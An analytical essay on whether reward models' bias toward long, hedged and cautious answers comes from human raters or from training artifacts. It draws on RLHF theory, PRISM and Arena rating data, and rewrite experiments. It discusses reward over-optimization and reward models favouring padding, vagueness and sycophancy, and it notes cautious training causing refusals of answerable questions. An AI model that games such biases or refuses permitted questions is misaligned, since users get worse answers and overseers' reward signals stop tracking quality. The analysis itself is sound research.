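# Length, hedging and caution in reward models: rater preference or optimization artifact

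## How ratings become rewards, and where a bias can enter

A reward model scores answers. Developers train it on human raters' choices between answers, then use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several chatbot answers. Reward models have a reputation for favouring answers that are longer, more hedged and more cautious than the question calls for. Raters may like such answers, in which case the reward model has learned their preference correctly. Or the training may create a preference that raters never had, or exaggerate a slight one. The difference matters beyond prose style, because the same process could give a model a value tilt, a systematic lean toward some values over others.

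OpenAI (2022) offered both explanations when it announced ChatGPT. It listed as a limitation that the model is often too wordy and overuses certain phrases, such as the reminder that it is a language model. It gave two causes. One was that trainers had biased the data by favouring long answers that "look more comprehensive", and the other was over-optimization, which it described as a well-known problem, citing *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). OpenAI did not say how much each contributed, so the trainers' preference could account for most of the wordiness or very little of it. The word "look" is also ambiguous, because the longer answers may have been more comprehensive.

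Elsewhere in the same list, OpenAI wrote that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it can answer correctly. In this account, the refusals are a side effect of the developers' deliberate choice rather than a result of trainers' preferences.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts. They collected comparisons from people, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and trained the summarizer to score well on the reward model. OpenAI used the same steps to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, wrote guidelines on what to reward, and answered questions in a shared chat room.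 A rater saw one prompt with four to nine answers and ranked them, which yields six pairwise comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine.

Raters disagree with each other, and with themselves on another day, so the standard way to turn pairs into scores is probabilistic. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

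Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the score gap that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

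The predicted choices depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding the same amount to all of those scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The formula also combines everything that influences a rater, including accuracy, tone and length, into a single number, r, and does not separate the reasons a developer would approve of from the others.

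Next comes the policy, the language model that developers train against the reward. Training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy writes y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that it would have done so before this stage of training. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model saw in training.

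This objective has an exact optimum:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, training therefore multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β = 1, the 60% preference for longer answers raises the odds of the longer answer by a factor of 1.5, which is exactly the raters' own 60 to 40. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so training amplifies a small preference in the labels into a large change in behaviour. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the formula shows the direction and limit of the change more than it predicts its size. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all the scores by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

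Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy. In best-of-n selection, they draw n answers from the unchanged model and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n, about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so best-of-n stays near that model even for large n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that under simplifying assumptions, and with n growing exponentially in the length of the answer, best-of-n approaches the KL-penalized optimum. Best-of-n is useful here because it involves no training algorithm, so if the selected answers are longer, the reward model's scores are responsible.

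Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy so that developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reward is then implicit in how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and a bias in the pairs can still reach the policy.

### One question, six answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot: "Can I take paracetamol and ibuprofen together?"

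| Version | Answer | Change from the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes. Most adults can take the two together. | None |
| Longer, with more information | Yes. Most adults can take the two together, because they work in different ways. Keep to the dose on each packet and take the ibuprofen with food. If you have a stomach ulcer or kidney disease, ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen. | New facts |
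| Padded | Great question! Many people wonder whether they can take these two painkillers together. The answer is yes: most adults can take the two together. So if you were wondering about taking both, most adults can. | More words, no new facts |
| With words of uncertainty | I think most adults can probably take the two together. | Same claim, lower stated confidence |
| Vague | It depends. Painkillers affect people differently, and various factors can play a role. | Unspecific claims replace a specific one |
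| Cautious | With a warning: Yes. Most adults can take the two together. I am not a doctor, so always consult a professional before taking any medicine. As a refusal: I can't give medical advice. Please ask a pharmacist. | A general disclaimer, or no answer |

A reward model may be right to score the informative version above the plain one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) accept in *A Long Way to Go* that length can be legitimate to reward when it comes with more information, and Stiennon and colleagues note that the best length for a summary depends on the tradeoff between brevity and coverage. Length bias is the part of a longer answer's higher score that its added content doesn't justify. A higher score for the padded version would be the clearest case, because its extra words add no information.

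People use "hedging" for several of these versions at once. Ouyang and colleagues give an example of an InstructGPT answer that hedges too much, in response to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The answer begins with a statement that accurate prediction is impossible, then lists factors such as the size of the ball, and ends with several possible outcomes, though the pumpkin would very likely explode. It combines expressed uncertainty, vagueness and length. Here "hedging" mainly means expressed uncertainty, words such as "I think" or "possibly" that lower the stated confidence of a claim. On the painkiller question, "probably" understates a well-established fact, but it would be honest on a question the model often gets wrong.

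The versions also differ in length, which can spoil an experiment. The answer with a warning is more than twice as long as the plain one, while the refusal is short. A reward model biased only toward length would score the answer with a warning above the plain one and so appear cautious. To measure a preference for warnings, a study has to compare the warning with some other addition of the same length.

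### Five places where a preference can enter

The simplest possibility is that the bias comes from the raters' own taste. Raters may prefer the padded answer to the plain one, without being told to, because it seems friendlier or more thorough. The Bradley–Terry fit then includes that preference in r, even though every later step works as designed.

Guidelines can lead raters to make the same choices even if they don't have that taste. The InstructGPT guidelines for final evaluations listed "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful, which works against length. But Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to reward epistemic humility, or readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge, and suspected that this instruction was partly responsible for the hedging. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first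 in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore reject the refusal in the painkiller example under the training priorities and judge it more favourably under the evaluation priorities.

The reward model may also learn a preference that the raters don't have. Suppose raters choose the informative answer over the plain one purely for its facts. Informative answers are usually longer, so a reward model can reproduce most of these choices by favoring length, which is far easier to detect than a useful fact about ibuprofen. Length then becomes a shortcut, a feature that the reward model relies on because it accompanied preferred answers in the data. The padded answer now gets a high score even though no rater chose one. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions fit the same comparisons, however many there are, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from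 a relevant one. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the shortcut can arise when a small group of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, dominates training while the model learns little from the rest.

Policy training can add to any bias in the reward model, either by amplifying it or through over-optimization, which means training so hard against the reward that the score rises while real quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues connect over-optimization with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their simplest illustration, the learned score equals true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If both are normally distributed, the noise slows the gain in true quality but never reverses it, so an actual decline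 requires some other kind of error.

The illustration also shows that the popular explanation for verbosity, over-optimization, is incomplete. Random noise does not systematically favour long answers over short ones. Over-optimization makes answers longer only if the reward model's errors correlate with length, and that correlation still needs to be explained.

The last place a bias can enter is the loss function, the quantity that the training algorithm minimizes, and this can happen without raters or a reward model. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to one prompt, rewards those that score above the group's average and penalizes those that score below it. It averages the loss over the tokens, or word pieces, of each answer before averaging over answers. An answer of 100 tokens with a penalty of 1 thus takes 0.01 per token, while an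 answer of 1,000 tokens takes 0.001. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, and short correct answers are rewarded more per token than long ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this bias and finds a similar division by length in many open-source versions of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the effects of correct and incorrect answers largely balance in GRPO, and that the problem is worse in a variant called GSPO. This type of flaw can lengthen or shorten answers, depending on how often the policy is right, but it doesn't directly explain disclaimers.

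### Quick choices and considered preferences

"Raters prefer it" can mean that raters chose an answer in a side-by-side comparison, or that they would still endorse that choice after reflection, which is a considered preference. Raters are paid to compare answers, often on subjects outside their expertise. They can see length at a glance but would have to search to find out whether ibuprofen is bad for the kidneys, so a rater in a hurry may well treat the longer answer as the more careful one. The rater might choose differently after checking the facts, or after using a chatbot that opens every reply with a compliment for a while. A considered preference could still favour the longer answer, since someone who skimmed past the line about kidney disease might be glad of it later.

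The conditions of rating work can widen the gap between ratings and what people would endorse on reflection. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could not see the context in which a customer would use an answer. They say the resulting preferences were shaped by the instructions, by the raters being paid, and by who paid them. In a project before Stiennon and colleagues' work, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by defining a good summary by the researchers' own judgment and training raters until they agreed with it. This makes the ratings more consistent with the researchers' standards, but it does not show whether the raters or Reddit readers would endorse those standards on reflection.

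The Bradley–Terry formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of one hidden score. Random rater errors shrink the estimated gap between two answers, but a consistent preference for answers that look thorough raises the score just as quality does, so the formula cannot separate the two. Evidence that raters pick longer answers in quick comparisons would therefore show that training did not create the preference, but it would not show whether people want the answers the trained model produces.

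### Four tests that separate the explanations

Researchers can give raters and reward models the same controlled pairs, such as the plain and padded answers above, and compare how strongly each prefers one answer. They can also balance the training data. Singhal and colleagues group pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and drop pairs until the longer answer wins as often as it loses. Researchers can also remove the preference from the reward, train or select answers with the edited reward, and ask raters whether the answers got worse. Or they can train without raters and check whether the same behaviour appears.

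| Where the preference enters | Same controlled pairs | Balanced training data | Preference removed | Training without raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's taste | Raters and reward model favour the feature about equally | Reward model loses the preference and predicts raters less well | Raters like the answers less | Feature does not grow |
| Guidelines | Both favour it, but raters stop when the guidelines change | Reward model loses the preference and predicts instructed raters less well | Instructed raters like the answers less; other people may not | Feature does not grow, unless a prompt that produces the labels repeats the guidelines |
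| Reward model | Reward model favours it more than raters do | Preference disappears at little cost in accuracy, or part of it survives | Raters like the answers as much or more | Feature can grow wherever it accompanies the preferred answers |
| Policy training | Raters and reward model roughly agree, and the policy overshoots both | Growth shrinks but may not stop | Raters like the answers more where the policy had overshot | Feature can grow under any imperfect reward that favours it |
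| Loss function | No preference in either | Length still shifts | Length still shifts until developers correct the loss | Length shifts even when a program checks the answers |

These predictions assume pure cases, and a real system can easily combine several. If raters have a mild preference, the reward model exaggerates it and β is low, every column would show a mixed pattern.

Training without raters can still pick up human preferences indirectly. Some datasets take their labels from website upvotes, which are human choices, or from a prompted language model, which has learned from human writing and often from human ratings. Rewards based on answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, avoid this influence.

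Removing a feature from the reward is the test closest to what developers want to know, but it is easy to get wrong. A convincing test has to train a policy or select answers with the edited reward, then measure other features of the output along with the removed one. Checking whether the edited reward model still predicts choices on a benchmark of existing answers is not enough, because a policy trained on the edited reward will write different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such benchmark score can distinguish a successful removal from one that shifts the pressure onto another feature, say from length to confident wording, or one that removes so much that real quality falls.

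## What raters reward when they compare answers to the same prompt

If raters prefer longer or more cautious answers, their ratings should show it before anyone trains a reward model on them. This can be checked in PRISM, a public dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 crowdworkers from dozens of countries to chat with language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two answers sampled from that model. The models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with some of the same people,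 explains that this was meant to limit the influence of length and to spare participants fatigue.

Length influenced the ratings anyway. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper that has not yet passed peer review, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 opening answers from 21 models. They wrote down their main tests before running them, but they did not register the plan publicly and had already looked at one overall correlation between length and rating.

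### How the regression isolates length

Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer and fitted

rating = conversation + model + position + Σ (weight × feature) + error.

The conversation term absorbs whatever the answers in one conversation share. Some participants rate generously and some questions are hard to answer well, but neither can affect the weights, because the regression only compares answers that the same person rated for the same message. The model term removes each model's average standing. Without it, a strong model that wrote long answers would make length look valuable. The position term removes the average effect of an answer's place on the screen. With these terms included, the regression roughly tests whether a model gets a better rating than usual when it writes more than usual, relative to the other models answering that message.

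Chen and colleagues measure length as the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 to 60 words counts as much as going from 100 to 200. They express each weight in rating points per standard deviation of the feature within conversations.

| Feature | Measure | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
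| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Few cut-off endings, invented dialogue or repetitions | +1.58 |
| Caution markers | Phrases such as "consult a", "please be careful" or "risk" | +0.05 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

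Length has the largest weight of the twelve features, but it explains only a small part of why people preferred one answer to another. The gap between the best and worst ratings in a conversation was typically 52 points, and a difference of one standard deviation in length corresponds to about a tenth of that gap. Model and position account for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raises this to 25.6%.

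The 5.56 points also can't be read as length bias, because the regression has no good measure of how much an answer contains. The closest measure, informational density, is a rate per 100 words. An answer twice as long at the same density has about twice as many names and numbers, and the regression attributes any effect of the extra ones to length.

The weight for caution markers is close to zero, and its standard error of 0.16 makes an effect much larger than a third of a point unlikely. Because the regression holds length constant, this weight compares cautious phrases with other text of the same length. The measure is crude because it also counts "risk" or "ethical" in answers that discuss those subjects. Still, participants did not even see answers with more of these phrases as safer. They rated refusals and disclaimers lower, although less so on controversial topics. These ratings therefore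 do not support the reputation of reward models for favouring caution.

In the later turns, one model wrote both answers, so a difference in skill between models cannot explain the choice. Longer answers still got higher ratings, by 1.84 points per standard deviation of length. The effects of relevance, coherence and refusal language also kept the same direction. The weights from the opening answers picked the preferred sample in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The length effect was smaller than in the opening round, which suggests that the model term had not removed every difference between the models there. A model can be unusually good on one kind of question and also write more about it. But two samples from the same model probably also differ less in content, so part of the drop would be expected if raters were responding to content.

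### Longer answers and other voters

The median answer in PRISM has 57 words, and a length limit cuts off 12.9% of the answers mid-sentence. A preference for 80 words over 50 under these conditions doesn't imply that people prefer 800 words to 500. The models also date from 2023. Votes from people who compare chatbots for their own reasons can help show whether the preference holds for answers of ordinary length.

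Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to whole models instead of single answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that ran the site added style to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in a style feature between their answers, and γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers, then normalized. Twenty extra tokens therefore change z much more when both answers are very short than when both are long. The design is similar to the PRISM regression because both answers respond to the same prompt and β_A and β_B account for each model's general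 quality.

LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of the normalized length difference is one standard deviation, an answer longer by that amount wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with lists are longer. Adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

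The estimate was stable over the following months. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the formula and obtained a weight of 0.238 for length, with no other feature above 0.05 in either direction. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many method changes since July 2025 but no new weight for length, so it is unclear how strongly voters favour longer answers from the models of 2026. There is also reason not to treat the weight as a constant. According to an August 2025 entry, Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers that draw on web search, and went back to the plain formula for that leaderboard.

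Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives win rates for much larger differences in length. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a chat application in which users occasionally compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties. These are raw win rates, so they include the effect of better models writing more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often writes long answers, ranked first before any adjustment and fourth after Scale AI adjusted for length. The preference for length remained in the adjusted analysis.

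Stiennon and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their summarizer had learned to write longer summaries, which could have accounted for its success with raters. They used a logistic regression that included the ratio of the two summaries' lengths to estimate how raters would have chosen between summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the preference for their largest model's summaries over the human-written references by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%, so length explained only a modest part of the model's advantage.

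All of these adjustments can take away credit that a longer answer deserves. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. If voters mostly like long answers for what they contain, the adjusted ranking is no closer to a ranking by "substance" than the raw one.

The preference for longer answers does not depend on a developer's guidelines. In PRISM, Chatbot Arena and Scale AI's application, people judged answers to their own questions, and nobody had trained them on what a good answer looks like. They still favoured longer answers in all three.

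### Do people want the length?

The PRISM participants also said what they wanted. Before the conversations, they rated how important it was to them that an AI gives answers that are, for example, factual and informative, safe, or creative. None of the items mentioned length, but participants could bring it up in the few lines of open feedback they wrote after each conversation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu searched these comments with keyword rules.

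The rules found that 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked at least once for shorter ones. This difference isn't surprising, since the models were limited to about 50 words. The rules also counted complaints that an answer was vague, general or generic as requests for length, though someone who complains of vagueness may want a specific fact rather than a longer answer. An independent coder checked a sample and estimated that the rules catch only about a fifth of the requests in either direction, so both percentages are too low. The ratio between them is also uncertain, because the rules could be catching anywhere from 12% to 56% of the requests for shorter answers.

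Even with this noise, the comments matched the ratings to some extent. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation of the measure. The result was similar when Chen, Zheng and Zhu used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants were not just describing the rating they had given. But requests within a conversation showed no clear relationship with the weight on length in that conversation, perhaps partly because the comments cover the whole conversation and the ratings cover only its opening answers.

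The importance ratings were less informative. How participants ranked the qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length. The raw importance scores predicted it somewhat, mainly because people who cared more about an AI reflecting their values rewarded length less. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did not expect this result and have no theory to explain it, so it needs replication before anyone builds on it.

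People also differed in how much they liked length. The average weight on length was 0.23, in units of each person's own spread of ratings, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would prefer the shorter answer. The same person's weight varied just as much between conversations, so the shorter answer would be preferred in roughly one conversation in six. These shares are rough, because a less demanding statistical method could not confirm that people differ consistently in their preference for length. If they are about right, training on a reward model that learns one average preference will lengthen answers for a minority who prefer shorter ones.

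There are at least three ways to explain the majority's preference. The most charitable is that people want the extra content. When an answer is around 57 words long, another sentence will often add a reason or example that the question called for. Length also mattered more when the participant had written a longer prompt, and it counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. There is usually more to cover in both cases, whereas someone who simply liked the look of a long answer would have no obvious reason to like it more then.

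Another possibility is that people treat length as a sign of quality without checking the quality itself. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of names and numbers had almost no relationship with that perception. However, the survey item combined "factual" and "informative", and a longer answer may well be more informative without being more accurate. If participants were using length as a sign of facts, those who cared most about facts should also have rewarded length most, and they did not. This is weak evidence against the idea, because nearly everyone rated facts as very important, which left little variation between participants to compare.

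Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after adjusting for length and formatting. It suspects that users take a slow answer for a carefully considered one, though it accepts that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the preference. If users do treat waiting time as a sign of careful thought, they could easily treat length the same way.

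People may not know what drives their choices. When PRISM participants gave reasons for a choice, the reasons closely matched the qualities they said they perceived in the answer and had little to do with its measured length. Some influences on votes are also hard to defend as preferences. In May 2026, Arena added a correction because voters in one type of comparison favoured whichever answer was on the left. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same participant rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. They searched specifically for large gaps, so the 44 cases are weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

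However, PRISM is a poor test of whether participants knew how length affected their choices, because the survey never asked about it. A participant who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be right, and may also have liked the longer answer. When participants brought up length unprompted, their comments agreed with their ratings from other conversations. Those who prioritized a quality such as safety also tended to prefer models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. Participants therefore seem to have partly understood their own preferences.

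When answers are as short as those in PRISM, raters probably prefer longer ones mainly because they want more content. The participants asked for more detail, and the preference was stronger where there was more to say. This explanation is much weaker at the lengths Scale AI studied, because neither LMSYS nor Scale AI measured what the additional text contained, and a user choosing between answers 1,500 words apart is unlikely to read every word of both. Even for the same rater, length could be a reasonable sign of content in short answers but a misleading one in long answers. If so, a reward model that correctly learned from short answers that its raters prefer more words would still score answers ten times as long incorrectly. None of these datasets can show the length at which this happens, since that would require giving raters the same facts at different lengths.

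## Reward models and raters judging the same rewritten answers

If training exaggerates a preference for length, a reward model should favour the longer of two answers more than people do when both judge the same pair. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They found that reward models and people disagree, on some features in more than half of the pairs. The reason is harder to establish, partly because people labelled only a small share of these reward models' training data.

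### Rewriting each answer twice

When a language model lengthens an answer, it may also correct a mistake or change the tone, and a reward model could be responding to those changes instead of the length. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used a method called RATE, which rewrites every answer twice. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to be longer, and then rewrote the long version to be shorter, each time with the instruction to change nothing else. The test compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so the side effects of rewriting should mostly cancel out.

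The researchers built 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single English sentences from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They could also call a tie. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because those questions needed specialist knowledge. For the other features, the judges were workers in the United States and United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, who had to justify each choice in writing.

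Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. All four had learned from one data collection, so they are not four independent tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

Skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher score.

Miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of raters choose different versions.

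"Miscalibration" here means disagreement between the reward model and the raters, not the usual mismatch between stated probabilities and outcomes. A reward model that copied the raters perfectly would never disagree with them and would have the same skew. But a model with the same skew can still disagree with the raters, because it can choose longer answers as often as they do without choosing the same ones.

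| Feature | Reward models choose the version with more of it | Raters choose it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Between 26% and 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than raters | About 50% | 40.6% |

Disagreement averaged 39.4% over the five features. The range for length is inferred from the gap between the two skews, which gives the minimum, and from that average, which gives the maximum.

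The raters' dislike of the longer versions was real but weak. After Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and three-way splits, the majority had chosen the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs, fewer than chance would produce. But their reported agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of these pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, or somewhat less often with a tie option. Different raters could therefore have reversed many of the majorities, and even an ideal reward model could not predict them all.

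The reward models' 60.1% is also not far above an even split. On length and jargon, they mostly lack the raters' dislike of the rewritten version, which is a milder fault than strongly preferring it. With jargon, they chose the rewritten version slightly less than half the time. If their choices were unrelated to the raters', the rates in the table would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs, so the scores were essentially no help in predicting where raters would object to jargon.

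Skew also ignores the size of the score difference. If raters choose lists 65% of the time and a reward model learns exactly that preference, it will score the list slightly higher in every pair, for a skew of 100%. The high skew for structure therefore doesn't prove that reward models exaggerate raters' preferences, especially as the raters' majorities were about as one-sided. Ignoring the size of the difference can't explain the result for length, because there the reward models and raters leaned in opposite directions.

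Bharadwaj and colleagues also had three chatbots judge the pairs: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbots disagreed with the human raters most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. So replacing raters with a chatbot can introduce preferences that the raters don't have.

### Who labelled the training data

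To find the source of the disagreement, Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference in each feature, such as the number of tokens, with which answer won. A positive correlation means that the answer with more of the feature tends to win. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation averaged −0.12 across the five features for raters and +0.36 for reward models. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs. On average, the raters mildly avoided these features and the reward models moderately favoured them. If the reward models were exaggerating the raters' preference, their average correlation would be strongly negative.

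Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 training examples. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. Jargon had a smaller advantage, at 54.4%. They suggest that reward models learn such imbalances as shortcuts and rely on them too much. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, however, the correlations in the training data were close to those among the raters, so the labels do not obviously contain the reward models' preference for padding or vagueness.

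Bharadwaj and colleagues call these labels human preferences, but most of them came from models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, who assembled the collection, list the annotator for each part of it:

| Annotator | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

Even the human share is smaller than it looks. In 6,709 of those pairs, Liu and colleagues applied a rule: a refusal wins if the request is harmful, and a compliant answer wins if it is harmless. That leaves 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the collection, in which the winner had a higher helpfulness score from people. (Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2 of the collection, so the shares may differ a little.)

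For its part of the data, ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preferred and rejected answers. ArmoRM often rated answers from a model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues suspected a bias and manually lowered the smaller model's scores a little. The GPT-4 pairs were meant to counteract known biases, including the one toward longer answers.

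A reward model trained on this collection learns mostly from another reward model. If its choices differ from those of people on Prolific, the difference may already have been in the labels. The experiment therefore shows that these reward models are poor substitutes for the raters, but it doesn't show that training distorted the models' choices.

The raters were also an unusual comparison group. They judged answers to other people's questions and had to explain their choices in writing to get paid. Their choices may therefore be closer to considered preferences than the quick ratings usually used to train reward models.

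### Retraining against each feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preference label unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

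| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Disagreement clearly fell only for vagueness (22.8 points in the main text) and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, which brought their overall rate closer to the raters', but their agreement with the raters on individual pairs barely rose. If every changed choice went from the longer version to the shorter one, about six in ten moved toward the raters and four in ten away from them, which is about what random changes would have achieved. This may be partly because the raters'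 majorities on length were so unstable.

In the new pairs, a feature such as length or lists also appears only in answers that were already worse. The reward model can therefore learn that long answers or lists are bad in general, which is a cruder rule than it would learn from the raters' choices. Raters liked lists, and the retrained models' preferences on structure ended up slightly further from the raters', though the change is within the margin of error.

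Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same rewriting prompts to create the training pairs and the test pairs. The reward models may therefore have learned to recognize how GPT-4o makes an answer vague or technical, in which case they would do less well on vague answers from other sources. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models on existing answers, barely changed, which rules out severe damage to the reward models.

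### Vagueness without extra length

The vagueness pairs control for length better than the length pairs control for content. GPT-4o first made each answer broader, touching on many aspects without explaining any of them. It then rewrote the broad version to go deeper into the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. A preference for longer answers therefore can't explain why the reward models favoured the vague versions. The judges were unanimous on about 57% of these pairs, far more often than on the length pairs.

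Part of the reward models' measured preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists, if many of the vague rewrites look like the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print. The question in that example is how researchers have studied clarification questions. The specific answer is written in ordinary paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Technological Approaches", with very little under each. The same reward models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time when only structure was meant to differ.

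Another limitation is that the judges were researchers in the field who had designed the test. They could easily see that a point labelled "Diverse Applications" had no content. Someone new to the subject might consider the same answer a useful overview. The result is good evidence that reward models miss a fault that experts notice, but it does not show whether ordinary raters reward vagueness too.

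### Information and padding

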